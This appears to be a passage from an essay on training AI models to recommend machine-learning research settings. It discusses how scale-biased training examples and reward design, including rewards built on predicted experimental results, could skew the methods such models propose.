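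This is good evidence that a model can learn to make its advice depend on scale. But the task was to choose settings, not to weigh a trick against a more scalable method. The training examples also always went from experiments that used less compute to ones that used more. A model trained only on such examples might learn to expect the next run to be larger, so a developer facing a plateau should add examples in which the next run is the same size.

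Training on small contests like the NanoGPT speedrun has the opposite danger, because a model rewarded for such results could learn to favor scale-specific tricks and then recommend them for runs thousands of times as large. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes training a model to propose research ideas, acknowledges that the best ideas in its small experiments may not work at larger scales. It suggests making scalability part of the training goal. That would suit a developer whose compute is growing, but on a plateau it would again teach the model to discount tricks. A better reward would be the gain measured at the scale where the developer intends to use the method.

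Such rewards take a lot of compute. The experiments behind Guo and colleagues' training environment took more than a million GPU-hours, about a quarter of what Reflection AI used to pretrain its Beam model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) avoids most of this computation by training one model on experimental results predicted by another. The predicted results also join the pool of past experiments used in later training. If the predictor overrated scalable methods, the model trained on its predictions would probably learn to propose them, and the false predictions would look like more evidence for those methods. A developer could limit this risk by regularly running some of the proposed experiments at its actual compute budget.
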